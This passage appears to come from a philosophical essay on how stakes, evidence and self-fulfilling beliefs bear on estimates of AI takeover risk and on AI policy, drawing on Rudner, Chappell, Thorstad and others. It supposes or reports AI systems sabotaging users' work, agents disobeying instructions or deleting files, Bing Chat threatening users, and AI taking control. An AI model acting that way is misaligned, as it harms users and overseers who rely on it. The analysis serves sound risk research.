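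The writer Cory Doctorow raises a different objection in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), on his site Pluralistic. On stage with him in Montreal, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio repeatedly said it would be irresponsible not to take measures against the possibility that superhuman AI would do terrible things. Doctorow, who doesn't think present techniques will lead to intelligence, calls this a version of Pascal's wager and asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He says companies have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a god, that Sam Altman of OpenAI wants $2 trillion to $3 trillion more, and that no failure would convince the companies to stop.

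This is a good question for people who are spending money to build superhuman AI, but Bengio was arguing for protection against it. Slowing that work would save much of the money Doctorow complains about. His question also applies to the cautious side, though. If twenty years pass without a takeover, will people who fear one admit they were wrong, or say it is still coming?

People who worry about takeover should at least become less worried as years pass without one. Suppose Ruth thinks that, once capable systems exist, the yearly risk of takeover is equally likely to be 2% or zero, which averages 1%. If it is 2%, the chance of getting through twenty years is about 67%. After twenty years without a takeover, her credence in the 2% figure should therefore fall from 50% to about 40%, and her estimate of the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8%. This is slow, and Doctorow could reasonably find it frustrating.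 But if her estimate keeps falling, it will eventually be too low for a given precaution to be worth taking. Pascal's gambler never reaches such a point, because an infinite reward multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite.

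## How the stakes bear on what one may believe and assert

Whether an estimate of takeover risk is low enough that a precaution is no longer worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Philosophers of science call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*. Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*.

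Rudner argued that moral judgments are part of scientific method itself. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies one, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. This argument is harder to dismiss than earlier ones, which pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study or that they have prejudices. Opponents could reply to those that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that good scientists try to suppress their prejudices.

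Rudner's examples include the hypotheses that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. A manufacturer could reasonably accept the claim about the buckles on evidence far too weak for the drug. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

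Researchers who run a statistical test have to choose how often to accept a false alarm. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 AI models for signs that they sabotage their users' work, and 100 of them do. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless models and misses 20 of the saboteurs. With a rate of 1%, it wrongly flags only 9 harmless models but misses 50 saboteurs. If missing a saboteur is ten times as bad as flagging a harmless model, the 5% rate does less than half as much damage as the 1% rate. If flagging a harmless model is ten times as bad as missing a saboteur, the 1% rate does less than a third as much damage as the 5% rate. The choice of rate therefore depends on which mistake is worse, and the laboratory can't determine that from statistics.

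### A threshold for acting

A short calculation makes Rudner's idea more exact. Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means acting on the claim when it is false, and M the cost of a miss, which means failing to act on it when it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1−p)F, and not acting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore better when pM is greater than (1−p)F, which is the same as

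p > F / (F + M)

| How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 19 times as bad | 5% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

The government's safety programme fits this formula. It costs 1 unit and cuts the risk of a takeover by a fifth, and a takeover would be a loss of 100. If no takeover is coming, running the programme is a false alarm that wastes 1 unit. If one is coming, skipping the programme is a miss that saves 1 unit but gives up an expected benefit of 20, for a net loss of 19. The threshold is therefore 1/(1+19), or 5%, as before. The moratorium costs 13 and halves the risk, so a false alarm loses 13, a miss loses 37, and the threshold is 26%.

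At 8%, then, Ruth should support the programme and oppose the moratorium. She can't sensibly say whether the evidence is strong enough to accept that a takeover is coming until she knows what she would be accepting it for.

People with the same credence can also disagree about how much harm a takeover or a policy would do. If a takeover would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, because it would deprive many future generations of any say in their lives, the threshold for the programme falls to 0.5%. If a moratorium would also delay new medicines, or give less careful countries a lead, its threshold rises. Two officials who both put the risk at 8% may therefore vote differently even if neither has misread the evidence.

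### Whether experts can leave the threshold to others

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people apply their own thresholds. One finding may be used in many decisions, and no single threshold would suit them all, as the programme and the moratorium show. On this view, Ruth should tell the government "8%" and let it decide whether that is high.

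This division of labour prevents the common mistake of counting the stakes twice. Suppose an adviser's honest estimate is 15%, but she reports 30% to be safe, because a takeover would be so terrible. The government already allowed for how terrible it would be when it set the threshold for the moratorium at 26%. Her report therefore leads it to impose a moratorium that gives up 13 units for an expected benefit of only 7.5.

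Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He said that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p has thereby accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgment. This isn't convincing as a claim about credences, because Ruth can have a credence of 8% without first accepting a hypothesis about her credence, just as she can be tired without first concluding that she is tired.

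Rudner's argument works better for what experts tell other people. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in it but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. Suppose the government sends Ruth a questionnaire that only lets her call the risk "low", "moderate" or "high" and doesn't define the words. She can't work out which box to tick from her 8% estimate alone. If she ticks "low", officials may ignore a risk that justifies the programme, and if she ticks "moderate", they may impose a moratorium that the risk doesn't justify. To choose, she has to consider which misunderstanding would be worse.

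Experts also make choices before they have a probability to report. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, recalls that philosophers had tried to keep values out of how scientists test claims against evidence, and found that they couldn't do so completely. Suppose researchers want to know how often an AI agent disobeys instructions. In 20 of 1,000 runs it clearly does, and in another 40 it does something ambiguous, such as deleting a file that nobody told it to delete or keep. The rate is 2% if the researchers count only the clear cases and 6% if they also count the ambiguous ones. They are more likely to count the ambiguous ones if they fear missing a danger more than raising a false alarm.

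They could publish both figures, which would be much better than choosing one silently. Someone would still have decided which runs were ambiguous, so this doesn't remove every value judgment, but it lets readers see the one that matters most. Rudner similarly thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgments, and that making them unconsciously leaves part of the method out of control. The adviser still has no excuse for turning 15% into 30%, because an expert can admit that her estimate depends on some debatable choices and still report the estimate she has.

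### Stakes and outright belief

Some philosophers think that stakes also affect what a person may believe. Quanbeck and Worsnip discuss a well-known pair of cases in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*. In one, you are in Boston waiting for a train to Providence, where you will spend a holiday with friends. A man on the platform says the train stops in Foxboro, and it hardly matters to you whether he is right. In the other, your career depends on getting to Foxboro quickly, and you overhear a similar conversation about a train that leaves in 15 minutes. Many people think you may believe that the train stops in Foxboro when you are going on holiday but not when your career is at stake, though your evidence is about equally good in both cases.

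*Pragmatic encroachment* is the view that a person needs more evidence for justified belief or knowledge when the stakes are higher. Suppose a novelist and a government minister both have Ruth's evidence and are 92% confident that there won't be a takeover. The novelist is choosing a setting for a book, and the minister is deciding whether to let an AI system run the power grid. On this view, the novelist may be justified in believing that there won't be a takeover while the minister isn't.

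Encroachment differs from pragmatism about reasons, which treats the benefits of a belief as reasons to hold it. Under encroachment, how bad a mistake would be changes only how much evidence the believer needs, and isn't itself a reason for or against the belief. The two views disagree about the company that offers Ruth $10,000 to believe that takeover is impossible. A pragmatist can count the money as a reason to believe it, while defenders of encroachment usually want to say that a bribe doesn't help justify a belief.

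Quanbeck and Worsnip describe several advantages of encroachment. It doesn't require anyone to believe something because of a bribe, which seems psychologically impossible. Its defenders also don't need to explain how to weigh practical reasons against evidence, because they weigh only evidence. But they have trouble saying which practical considerations should count. They want to include the consequences of missing the train and exclude bribes, threats and hopes of heaven, and Worsnip has argued that none of their best principles draws this distinction.

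The difficulty matters for takeover because, on some versions of encroachment, a person needs less evidence when *not* believing would be harmful. Nadia, the mother whose evenings are spoiled by her fear of AI, could then say that because of her distress, she needs less evidence to believe there won't be a takeover. A defender of encroachment could answer that only the harm from relying on a false belief affects how much evidence a person needs. That would exclude Nadia's distress, but not every threat, because someone could threaten to fine her if she relied on the belief and it turned out to be false.

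Quanbeck and Worsnip propose an alternative called *permissivist pragmatism*. They think the evidence sometimes permits a reasonable person either to believe something or to suspend judgment about it, and that practical considerations can then determine which the person should do. The evidence about the train may permit both, and your career is a good reason to suspend judgment and ask a guard. Likewise, the minister should suspend judgment about takeover if the evidence permits it. This is close to the view that Ziska attributes to Nozick, in which a person chooses between beliefs that fit the same evidence by considering their benefits. But Quanbeck and Worsnip's view concerns whether a person should believe something outright, not which number Owen may pick from a range.

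Encroachment and permissivist pragmatism both imply that, in practice, the minister shouldn't treat the question as closed. Neither view changes her 8% credence in a takeover. The most common version of encroachment concerns how much evidence outright belief requires. Quanbeck and Worsnip mention that someone could also be a permissivist about credences and say that the same evidence allows both 70% and 80%, but their own proposal doesn't depend on this. Of the views discussed so far, only pragmatism about reasons would let Owen lower his credence from 10% to 2% because he would sleep better.

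There is a good reason for stakes to affect outright belief more than credence. According to Fogal's *Reasons and Belief*, philosophers often say that people who fully believe something tend to rely on it in their reasoning, treat the question as settled and resist reopening it, whereas people who are merely very confident don't have to do any of this. A minister who believes outright that there won't be a takeover may stop paying for monitoring, while a minister who is 92% confident can still consider how much to spend guarding against the other 8%. High stakes make it dangerous to treat the question as settled, but they aren't evidence about whether a takeover will happen.

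The same is true of what people say in public. If the minister announces that AI will never take control, people may drop precautions they need. If a campaigner announces that AI certainly will, people may needlessly accept drastic measures or give up their careers. Ruth's evidence doesn't support the campaigner's claim at all, and its support for the minister's claim seems too weak when so much depends on it. Either of them could more safely say that a takeover is unlikely but possible, or give a probability.

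### Who has to prove what

Criminal courts place the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is ten times as bad, a court that follows the threshold formula should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. People on both sides of the argument about AI reason like this, but they disagree about which mistake is worse.

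Narayanan and Kapoor think those who would restrict freedom must justify doing so. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask readers to imagine that the two of them have predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Anyone would want to see their evidence, because stating a probability doesn't justify it. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby owes nobody an explanation, since readers are free to ignore them. But people have to obey laws, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to explain any forecast behind a law, especially if it would burden some people much more than others.

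Imposing a law that the government can't explain could be counted as an extra cost. If avoiding that is worth 2 units, the programme's total cost rises from 1 to 3 and its threshold from 5% to 15%, so Ruth's 8% would no longer be enough. But Narayanan and Kapoor seem to hold the stricter view that no probability, however high, justifies a restriction unless the government can explain where the probability came from. That demand is reasonable for the moratorium, but less so for low-cost measures such as incident reporting, which officials can defend by saying that some AI agents have exceeded their instructions and that nobody yet knows how serious the problem is.

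Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, puts the burden on people who would do nothing. He is a philosopher, and wrote the piece in response to other philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk. His argument has four premises:

1. Humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it will arrive within five years.
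2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if progress is gradual, humans could plausibly lose power little by little.
4. People shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction. A 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to make the risk credible.

He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions, and leaves open what the precautions should be.

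The 1% in this argument is the chance that superintelligence will arrive, not the chance of a takeover. If it then had a 10% chance of taking over, the risk of takeover would be 0.1%. A measure that cut that risk by a fifth would be worth only 0.02 units, a fiftieth of what the programme costs. Chappell's 1% is a minimum, and he may think the real figure is much higher. But the minimum alone supports only cheap precautions and some research, so it doesn't settle most disputes about regulation.

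A commenter on Chappell's post rejects even the 1%. He says that superintelligence might arrive in any of many decades, so any particular one should start with a probability far below 1%, and anyone who claims more has the burden of proof. He thinks current language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, so their progress is poor evidence that it is near. Chappell answers that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade with surprisingly rapid progress, when a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than in a decade picked at random. Another commenter supposes a 25% chance over the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade, and even a fifth of that would be 0.5%, which he considers worth worrying about.

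Chappell is right that the present decade isn't a random one. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament also underestimated AI progress, which gives some reason to distrust an assumption of slow change. But the commenter fairly objects to using experts' concern as evidence, because people who expect superintelligence are more likely to work on it.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2025) makes a more general objection to arguments like Chappell's. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he describes a *nontrivial probability gambit*, in which someone gives an implausible claim a probability such as 1%, without much new evidence, and then relies on the enormous stakes to justify the conclusion. His main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period that will be followed by a very long and safe one. But he also thinks that claims of a large near-term risk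 from AI need more support than they have received.

Thorstad points out that anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this one a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Because countless strong claims about the distant future are possible and they can't all be likely, he thinks each should start with a tiny probability and rise only if someone gives a good argument for it. He adds that an argument becomes much less likely to be right when it depends on several improbable claims. If it relies on four separate claims and each gets 1%, the chance that all four are true could be as low as one in 100 million.

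In the comments, Chappell replies that he used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. The Thorstad paper he was criticising had called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive", and Chappell's point was that an inconclusive case can still leave a probability high enough to matter. He also thinks the carols are far less credible than the time of perils. Both are partly right, since an unproven claim can have a non-negligible probability, but high stakes are no reason to set that probability at 1%.

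Thorstad's starting point is more persuasive for a detailed story about the next million years than for an AI takeover, because a takeover could happen in many ways and Ruth's estimate depends on only three factors. Suppose a sceptic accepts her 80% chance that someone will build systems capable of taking control but thinks the total risk is one in 10,000. Then the chance that such systems would try, multiplied by the chance that they would succeed, must be about one in 8,000, which means roughly 1.1% for each if they are equal. The sceptic may have good reasons for figures that low. But a rule about who must prove what doesn't produce an estimate, so he has to give those reasons, just as Ruth has to give hers for 40% and 25%.

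### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Politicians and researchers had a similar argument about AI regulation. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. In the same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published an essay in favour of evidence-based AI policy. They thought the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

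Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can prevent people from getting the evidence they need. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users, and Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions encouraged engineers to neglect warnings before it exploded in 1986. But nine successes are weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, there would be a 39% chance of nine safe flights.

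The point about disclosure is the strongest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's new model has a dangerous flaw. If the company doesn't have to look for flaws or report them, the public might hear about a real one only 20% of the time, so silence lowers the probability only to about 8%. If the company has to run tests and publish the results, and the tests would reveal a real flaw 90% of the time, a clean report lowers it to about 1%. So a disclosure rule can help the public even if it reveals no danger, because a clean report is better evidence of safety than silence.

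Casper and colleagues also argue that industries use calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it shouldn't act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and note how closely this resembles recent statements about AI. They add that five of the essay's 17 authors had business interests in AI that the essay didn't disclose. This is a reason to read the essay carefully, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. The historical comparison is selective, because tobacco and fossil fuels were real dangers. To judge how often calls for more evidence are mistaken, one would also have to count the times they stopped a government from acting on a danger that didn't exist.

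In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025, Bommasani, Ho and colleagues again argued that governing AI well requires evidence. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, the article explains how policymakers can add to the evidence now. Casper and colleagues have a similar aim and propose 15 regulatory goals that would help people identify and study risks.

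The threshold formula may explain why the two groups can agree on this and still disagree about other laws. A rule that makes companies report incidents needs little evidence because it would do little harm if it turned out to be unnecessary, while an unnecessary moratorium would do a great deal of harm, so the evidence for one should be much stronger. People who demand the same standard of evidence for both ignore this difference, as do people who treat an argument for reporting rules as an argument for a moratorium.

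### Whether to state a p(doom)

If experts should report probabilities, it seems Ruth should tell people her p(doom). There are several objections to this besides the complaint that such numbers encourage fatalism.

One objection is that the term is vague. Even if Ruth talks only about takeover, she could truthfully say either 8% or 10%, because 8% is her overall estimate and 10% is her estimate assuming someone builds systems capable of it. She can easily answer this objection by saying exactly what her number refers to.

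False precision is a harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", and think people find a risk more credible when someone attaches a number to it. A listener who hears "8%" could easily think that Ruth has ruled out 7% and 9%. She could say "somewhere around one in twelve", or give a range. If she gives a range of 0.5% to 24% because she would defend any figure in it, the government can see that her estimate doesn't clearly put the risk above or below the programme's 5% threshold. But she should give her best guess too, because a government that has to choose now needs a single figure to compare with 5%.

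People may also state a number to show which group they belong to. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect AI safety researchers who give high estimates of doing this, and an engineer might give a very low one to seem level-headed. This is a good reason to collect estimates privately and before any discussion, and for listeners to care more about Ruth's arguments than about her number, which may reflect her social circle more than the risk from AI.

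Repeating numbers can also make people count the same opinion twice. Suppose Ruth's own reading of the evidence suggests 4%, but she respects a friend who says 20%. She gives the friend's view a quarter of the weight and arrives at 8%. A journalist then averages her 8% with the friend's 20% and reports 14%. Averaging their independent judgments would have given 12%. With hundreds of people who have all read each other's estimates, the error could be much larger, and nobody would know its size. Ruth can help by giving both figures, the 4% she would have reached alone and the 8% she believes.

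These objections are good reasons to state a number carefully, but words like "serious" and "unlikely" have most of the same problems. They are vaguer than numbers, people use them to show loyalty, and they spread between people just as easily. They also hide disagreements. Suppose two ministers agree that takeover is "a real risk", but one means 2% and the other means 30%. They may work together for months before discovering that one opposes the safety programme and the other wants a moratorium. If they had exchanged rough numbers on the first day, they could have used those months to discuss the reasons for their estimates.

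In one discussion of Chappell's work, a critic kept arguing that superintelligence wasn't imminent, and Chappell had to explain that he was claiming only a chance above 1%, which is compatible with thinking that it almost certainly isn't. Under Thorstad's essay, a reader suggested that the dispute was about whether the time of perils hypothesis deserved a very low credence, and said he would probably side with Chappell if "very low" meant below about one in 10,000. Nobody could have checked these numbers, but stating them made clear what the participants disagreed about.

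Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this use of numbers, since they object to basing public policy on them, not to discussing them. An official can ask her advisers for their estimates to find out where they differ, then defend her decision to the public with the reasons behind those estimates. If she refuses to think about probabilities, she still has to decide about the programme, and if she rejects it, she acts as someone who thought the risk was below 5% would. She may have a good reason that doesn't depend on the probability, but if she doesn't, her colleagues can fairly ask how likely she thinks a takeover is.

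## When the belief changes the outcome

An official who publicly estimates the risk of an AI takeover may raise or lower that risk by doing so. William James, who defended believing ahead of the evidence, thought beliefs that affect the outcome deserved special treatment. He imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape danger only by making a terrible leap. The climber has never made such a jump, so he has no evidence that he can. He will probably jump well if he is confident, but if he broods on his lack of evidence, he will hesitate until he is exhausted and trembling, then miss his footing and fall. James concluded that the climber should believe he will succeed.

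James thought this was true of many facts that depend on people, including facts about groups, but not of facts like the movement of the stars, which hope cannot change. In his example, a few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers because the robbers count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone else helps. If every passenger expected the whole carriage to rise, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains.

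Confidence could improve the climber's chance of landing safely without guaranteeing it, though James writes as if confidence guaranteed a safe landing and doubt guaranteed a fall. Suppose the climber's chance is 40% if he has no confidence and rises evenly to 80% if he is certain. A certain climber is overconfident, since he still falls one time in five. The only accurate level of confidence is about 67%, because at that level his chance of landing safely is also about 67%. But he is more likely to survive if he is certain, so the most useful belief is more confident than the accurate one.

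It also matters that James's climber has no other way down. If there were a hidden path that was 90% safe, a climber who was sure he could make the leap would see no reason to look for it.

### When a shared belief is accurate

The same reasoning applies to takeover. Let b be the credence in a takeover that people share, and let r(b) be the risk when they share it. The shared belief is accurate only when

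b = r(b)

If beliefs about the risk of an AI takeover don't affect that risk, it is a fixed number and people only have to find out what it is. But the risk may depend on how high people believe it is.

Suppose alarm lowers the risk of AI takeover because alarmed people take precautions, and that r = 0.4 − 0.3b, where r is the actual risk and b is the probability everyone assigns to a takeover. The risk is 40% if everyone dismisses the danger and 10% if everyone is certain of disaster. If everyone believes the risk is 10%, it is actually 37%, and if everyone believes it is 50%, it is actually 25%. The shared belief is accurate only when b = 0.4 − 0.3b, which makes b about 31%.

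People could reach this figure by repeatedly adopting the risk that their last belief produced. If they began at 10%, they would move to 37%, then 29%, then 31%. This works because the risk responds only mildly to changes in belief. If r were 0.9 − 1.5b, the accurate belief would be 36%, but people who began at 30% would go to 45%, 22.5%, 56% and 6%, landing further from 36% each time. A forecaster who knew the formula could announce 36% at once.

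In the milder case, truth and usefulness conflict. The risk is 31% if people believe the accurate figure, but it would be 10% if everyone were certain of disaster, so anyone who could control public opinion would be tempted to exaggerate. But people who learned the formula could no longer be certain of disaster, and might distrust the next warning. The exaggeration would also be unnecessary if people were willing to take the same precautions when they believed the risk was 31%, because the precautions are what lower it.

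Alarm could also raise the risk, for example if frightened governments rush to build powerful AI before their enemies do. Suppose the risk is 10% when the shared belief b is below 30%, and 60% otherwise. Then only two shared beliefs would be accurate, 10% and 60%. Someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either, though almost anyone would rather live with the lower risk.

The Brier score, which penalises squared error, can break the tie, but only by how predictable the outcome is. The expected penalty is 0.09 for people who believe 10% when the risk is 10%, and 0.24 for people who believe 60% when the risk is 60%, because events are harder to predict when their chance is closer to 50%. If alarm raised the risk to 95% instead of 60%, the expected penalty for believing 95% would be less than 0.05. Forecasters who chose their beliefs to minimise the penalty would then choose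 the belief that makes disaster almost certain over the one that keeps the risk at 10%.

This kind of case also creates a problem for honest forecasters. Suppose Ruth knows how the risk depends on belief but thinks society is equally likely to settle on 10% or 60%. Her own credence should be 35%. If she publishes that figure and everyone adopts it, they will be above the 30% threshold and the risk will become 60%. She would do better to publish that the risk is 10% if people's credence stays below the threshold and 60% if it goes above, because that remains true however they respond.

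Nobody knows the real r(b). Some people seem to expect alarm to lower the risk, since three of the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study reduced their estimates because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention. Who holds the belief also matters, since a change of mind among the heads of five AI companies might affect the risk more than the same change among five million other people.

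### Choosing a belief that will come true

If 10% and 60% would each be accurate once shared, evidentialists can't object that either would be false. The same issue came up with Reisner's machine, which displays a number that depends on the one you expect. In that case, it seemed acceptable to choose between the two numbers that would prove correct by considering which one would win a prize.

The philosopher David Velleman (1989) argues in *Epistemic Freedom* that people are often in this position regarding their own actions. Someone deciding whether to go for a walk may believe that she will or that she won't, without waiting for evidence, because whichever she settles on will come true. Berislav Marušić (2015), in *Evidence and Agency*, considers harder cases, such as giving up smoking. He thinks that a smoker who has good reason to quit can believe that she will, even though she knows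 many people who try to quit fail, because whether she smokes is up to her.

Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul (2019) make a more cautious claim in *Grit*. Someone with a long and difficult goal meets many setbacks, and would give up too early if she lost confidence at each one. Morton and Paul think she can reasonably demand more evidence than an impartial observer would before concluding that she will fail, but that she can't ignore the evidence forever.

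Velleman's and Marušić's arguments rely on a person's control over her own actions, and nobody has that kind of control over whether AI takes over. A prime minister comes closer than most people. Suppose 20 governments would each keep an agreement to limit dangerous AI if they expected the others to keep it. The prime minister of one of them can believe that her own government will comply because she intends to make sure it does. She doesn't control the other 19, so to believe that they will comply she needs evidence, such as signatures, inspections and their past conduct.

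People can therefore choose between 10% and 60% for practical reasons only if they can decide as a group. If the 20 governments meet and commit to caution, they can leave believing that the risk is 10%, and their commitment will have made that true. A person who adopts the 10% alone, while everyone else stays at 60%, has a false belief, like the one passenger who stands up to the robbers because he has persuaded himself that the others will follow.

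None of this helps Owen, who wanted to put the risk at 2% so that he could sleep. The risk wouldn't be 2% even if everyone in the world believed it was. In the case where alarm lowers the risk, a shared belief of 2% would produce a risk of 39.4%.

### Whether a p(doom) is fatalistic

People who worry about AI disagreed in 2026 about whether they should state a p(doom). Critics said that doing so treats a choice as something to forecast, like the weather. A person asked for the probability that she will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute would naturally decide whether to say it. Stating a probability can also change it. A man who tells his wife that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years may make her doubt his commitment. If she answers that she would now say 14%, he may start to doubt hers. Likewise, when the head of an AI company predicts that no other company will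 slow down, the others may take this to mean that his won't either.

The critics also pointed out that a low p(doom) can give the opposite of the intended impression. Some people give a low number because they are sure that humanity will slow down once the danger becomes obvious, but their listeners hear only that the risk is low and see no reason to slow down.

Others replied that it is fine to predict what you can influence. A person alone at her computer with no reason to speak can correctly predict that she almost certainly won't say "Zimbabwe", because her estimate already takes her plans into account. They added that hardly anyone has much influence over a takeover. One participant guessed that switching from his worst choices to his best would change p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points. The critics answered that humanity's decision is made up of individual ones. A voter who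 thinks her vote won't matter is usually right, but elections wouldn't work if everyone reasoned that way.

The reply shows that a p(doom) makes sense, and it is right that most people can do little to change it. But it doesn't address how the number affects an audience. Ten million people who each know they can't change the 8% themselves may mistakenly conclude that nothing can.

A proposal that meets much of the objection is to state probabilities that are conditional on what people do. Suppose Ruth and two friends, Priya and Karl, all have a p(doom) of 8%, counting only takeover. They reach it in different ways:

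| | Chance of a strong international agreement | Risk with the agreement | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 40% | 2% | 12% | 8% |
| Priya | 90% | 2% | 62% | 8% |
| Karl | 40% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Priya thinks the agreement would reduce the risk by 60 percentage points, Ruth thinks by 10, and Karl thinks not at all. If all three only say "8%", a government can't tell that Priya regards the agreement as essential. Worse, it may find her number reassuring and decide not to sign.

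The conditional figures also help us estimate how much one person can change the risk. By Ruth's figures, a president who could raise the chance of an agreement from 40% to 80% would halve the overall risk to 4%. A volunteer who raised the chance by one in a million would lower the risk by 0.00001 percentage points. Both can use the same estimate without pretending to have more or less influence than they do.

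Conditional estimates can mislead too. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a frightening AI incident. If it happens, governments will probably sign an agreement (80%), and the risk of takeover will be 20% with the agreement and 40% without it. If it doesn't happen, they probably won't sign one (10%), and the risk will be 1% with it and 2% without. The agreement halves the risk in both situations. But someone who knew only whether governments had signed should put the risk at 18% if they had and 9% if they hadn't, because governments mostly sign after an incident, when the risk is higher. So Ruth needs to say how much an agreement would change the risk in given circumstances, and not just how worried she would be on hearing of one.

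Someone who can do nothing about AI may still want the overall figure, for instance to decide how much to save for retirement. Stating it alongside the conditional figures does no harm.

### Hope, alarm and effort

The most familiar way a belief can affect the risk is through motivation. People often say that despair leads to giving up, or that false comfort leads to laziness. Experiments give each claim some support, but less than people tend to assume.

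In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (2015), the psychologists Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore asked people when others should be optimistic and then tested whether optimism worked. People recommended more optimism to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making it. They also thought optimism improved results more when a person had a lot of influence over the outcome. In the tests, optimistic participants persisted longer, but their performance improved less than people had expected.

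The advice people gave fits James's climber well, since he needs an accurate estimate while choosing a route and confidence once he has to jump. It is harder to apply to AI safety, where the two stages overlap. A researcher like Tomas, who works on a method for controlling AI, must decide every few months whether to continue with it or try another. If optimism makes him persist but doesn't make him much better at the work, it will help only if the method is worth pursuing.

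In a much larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short climate change interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The effects were small and mostly limited to people who weren't sceptical about climate change. Making the problem feel closer raised belief in it by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6%. A gloomy message meant to provoke negative emotions increased information sharing the most, by 12.1%. Participants could also have trees planted by working through a tedious task. None of the interventions made people do more of this work, and several, including the gloomy message, made them do less.

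Alarm alone may lead people to share a warning but leave the work on the problem to someone else. Sharing can still help if the aim is to persuade a government, because officials respond partly to what people are talking about.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines that described AI as a catastrophic danger, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe whichever headlines they read. So talk of takeover doesn't seem to reduce concern about present harms.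 But the experiments measured only what people said after reading headlines, so they can't show whether anyone took precautions or gave up hope.

A message about takeover can probably also change what people say and share easily, without changing how hard they work. The sizes of the effects are a poor guide, because a few minutes of dull work for the sake of a tree is very different from ten years of research or a minister's decision to delay a profitable technology. The participants were also mostly members of the public, whereas takeover risk may depend on a few thousand engineers and officials. People who have chosen such work may respond to bad news by trying harder, and none of these experiments tested them. Reading a single message is also unlike spending years among colleagues who expect disaster. So the evidence doesn't show whether r(b) rises or falls for the people who matter most,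 and it gives Ruth little reason to adjust her public estimate to account for its effect on morale.

### Whether believing in a race creates one

A belief about a rival is a better candidate for a self-fulfilling belief. Suppose two governments can each race to build powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a result worth 10. A government that races gets 6 whatever the other does, and one that holds back while the other races gets nothing. If a government thinks the other will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average, so it should hold back only if q is above 60%.

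If each government thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will hold back, both will, and their trust will prove justified. If each puts the chance at 50%, both will race, and each will see the other's conduct as proof that it was right to be suspicious. The facts about the technology are the same in both cases. An official who publicly says that a race has already begun could therefore help start one.

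This depends on the numbers, though. If racing against a cautious rival were worth 12 instead of 6, each government would race whatever it believed about the other, and a more trusting speech would change nothing. AI companies may be closer to this situation, because a company can earn a lot by getting ahead even if it doesn't fear its competitors. Before blaming a race on beliefs, one would need to know whether the racers would have stopped if they had trusted each other.

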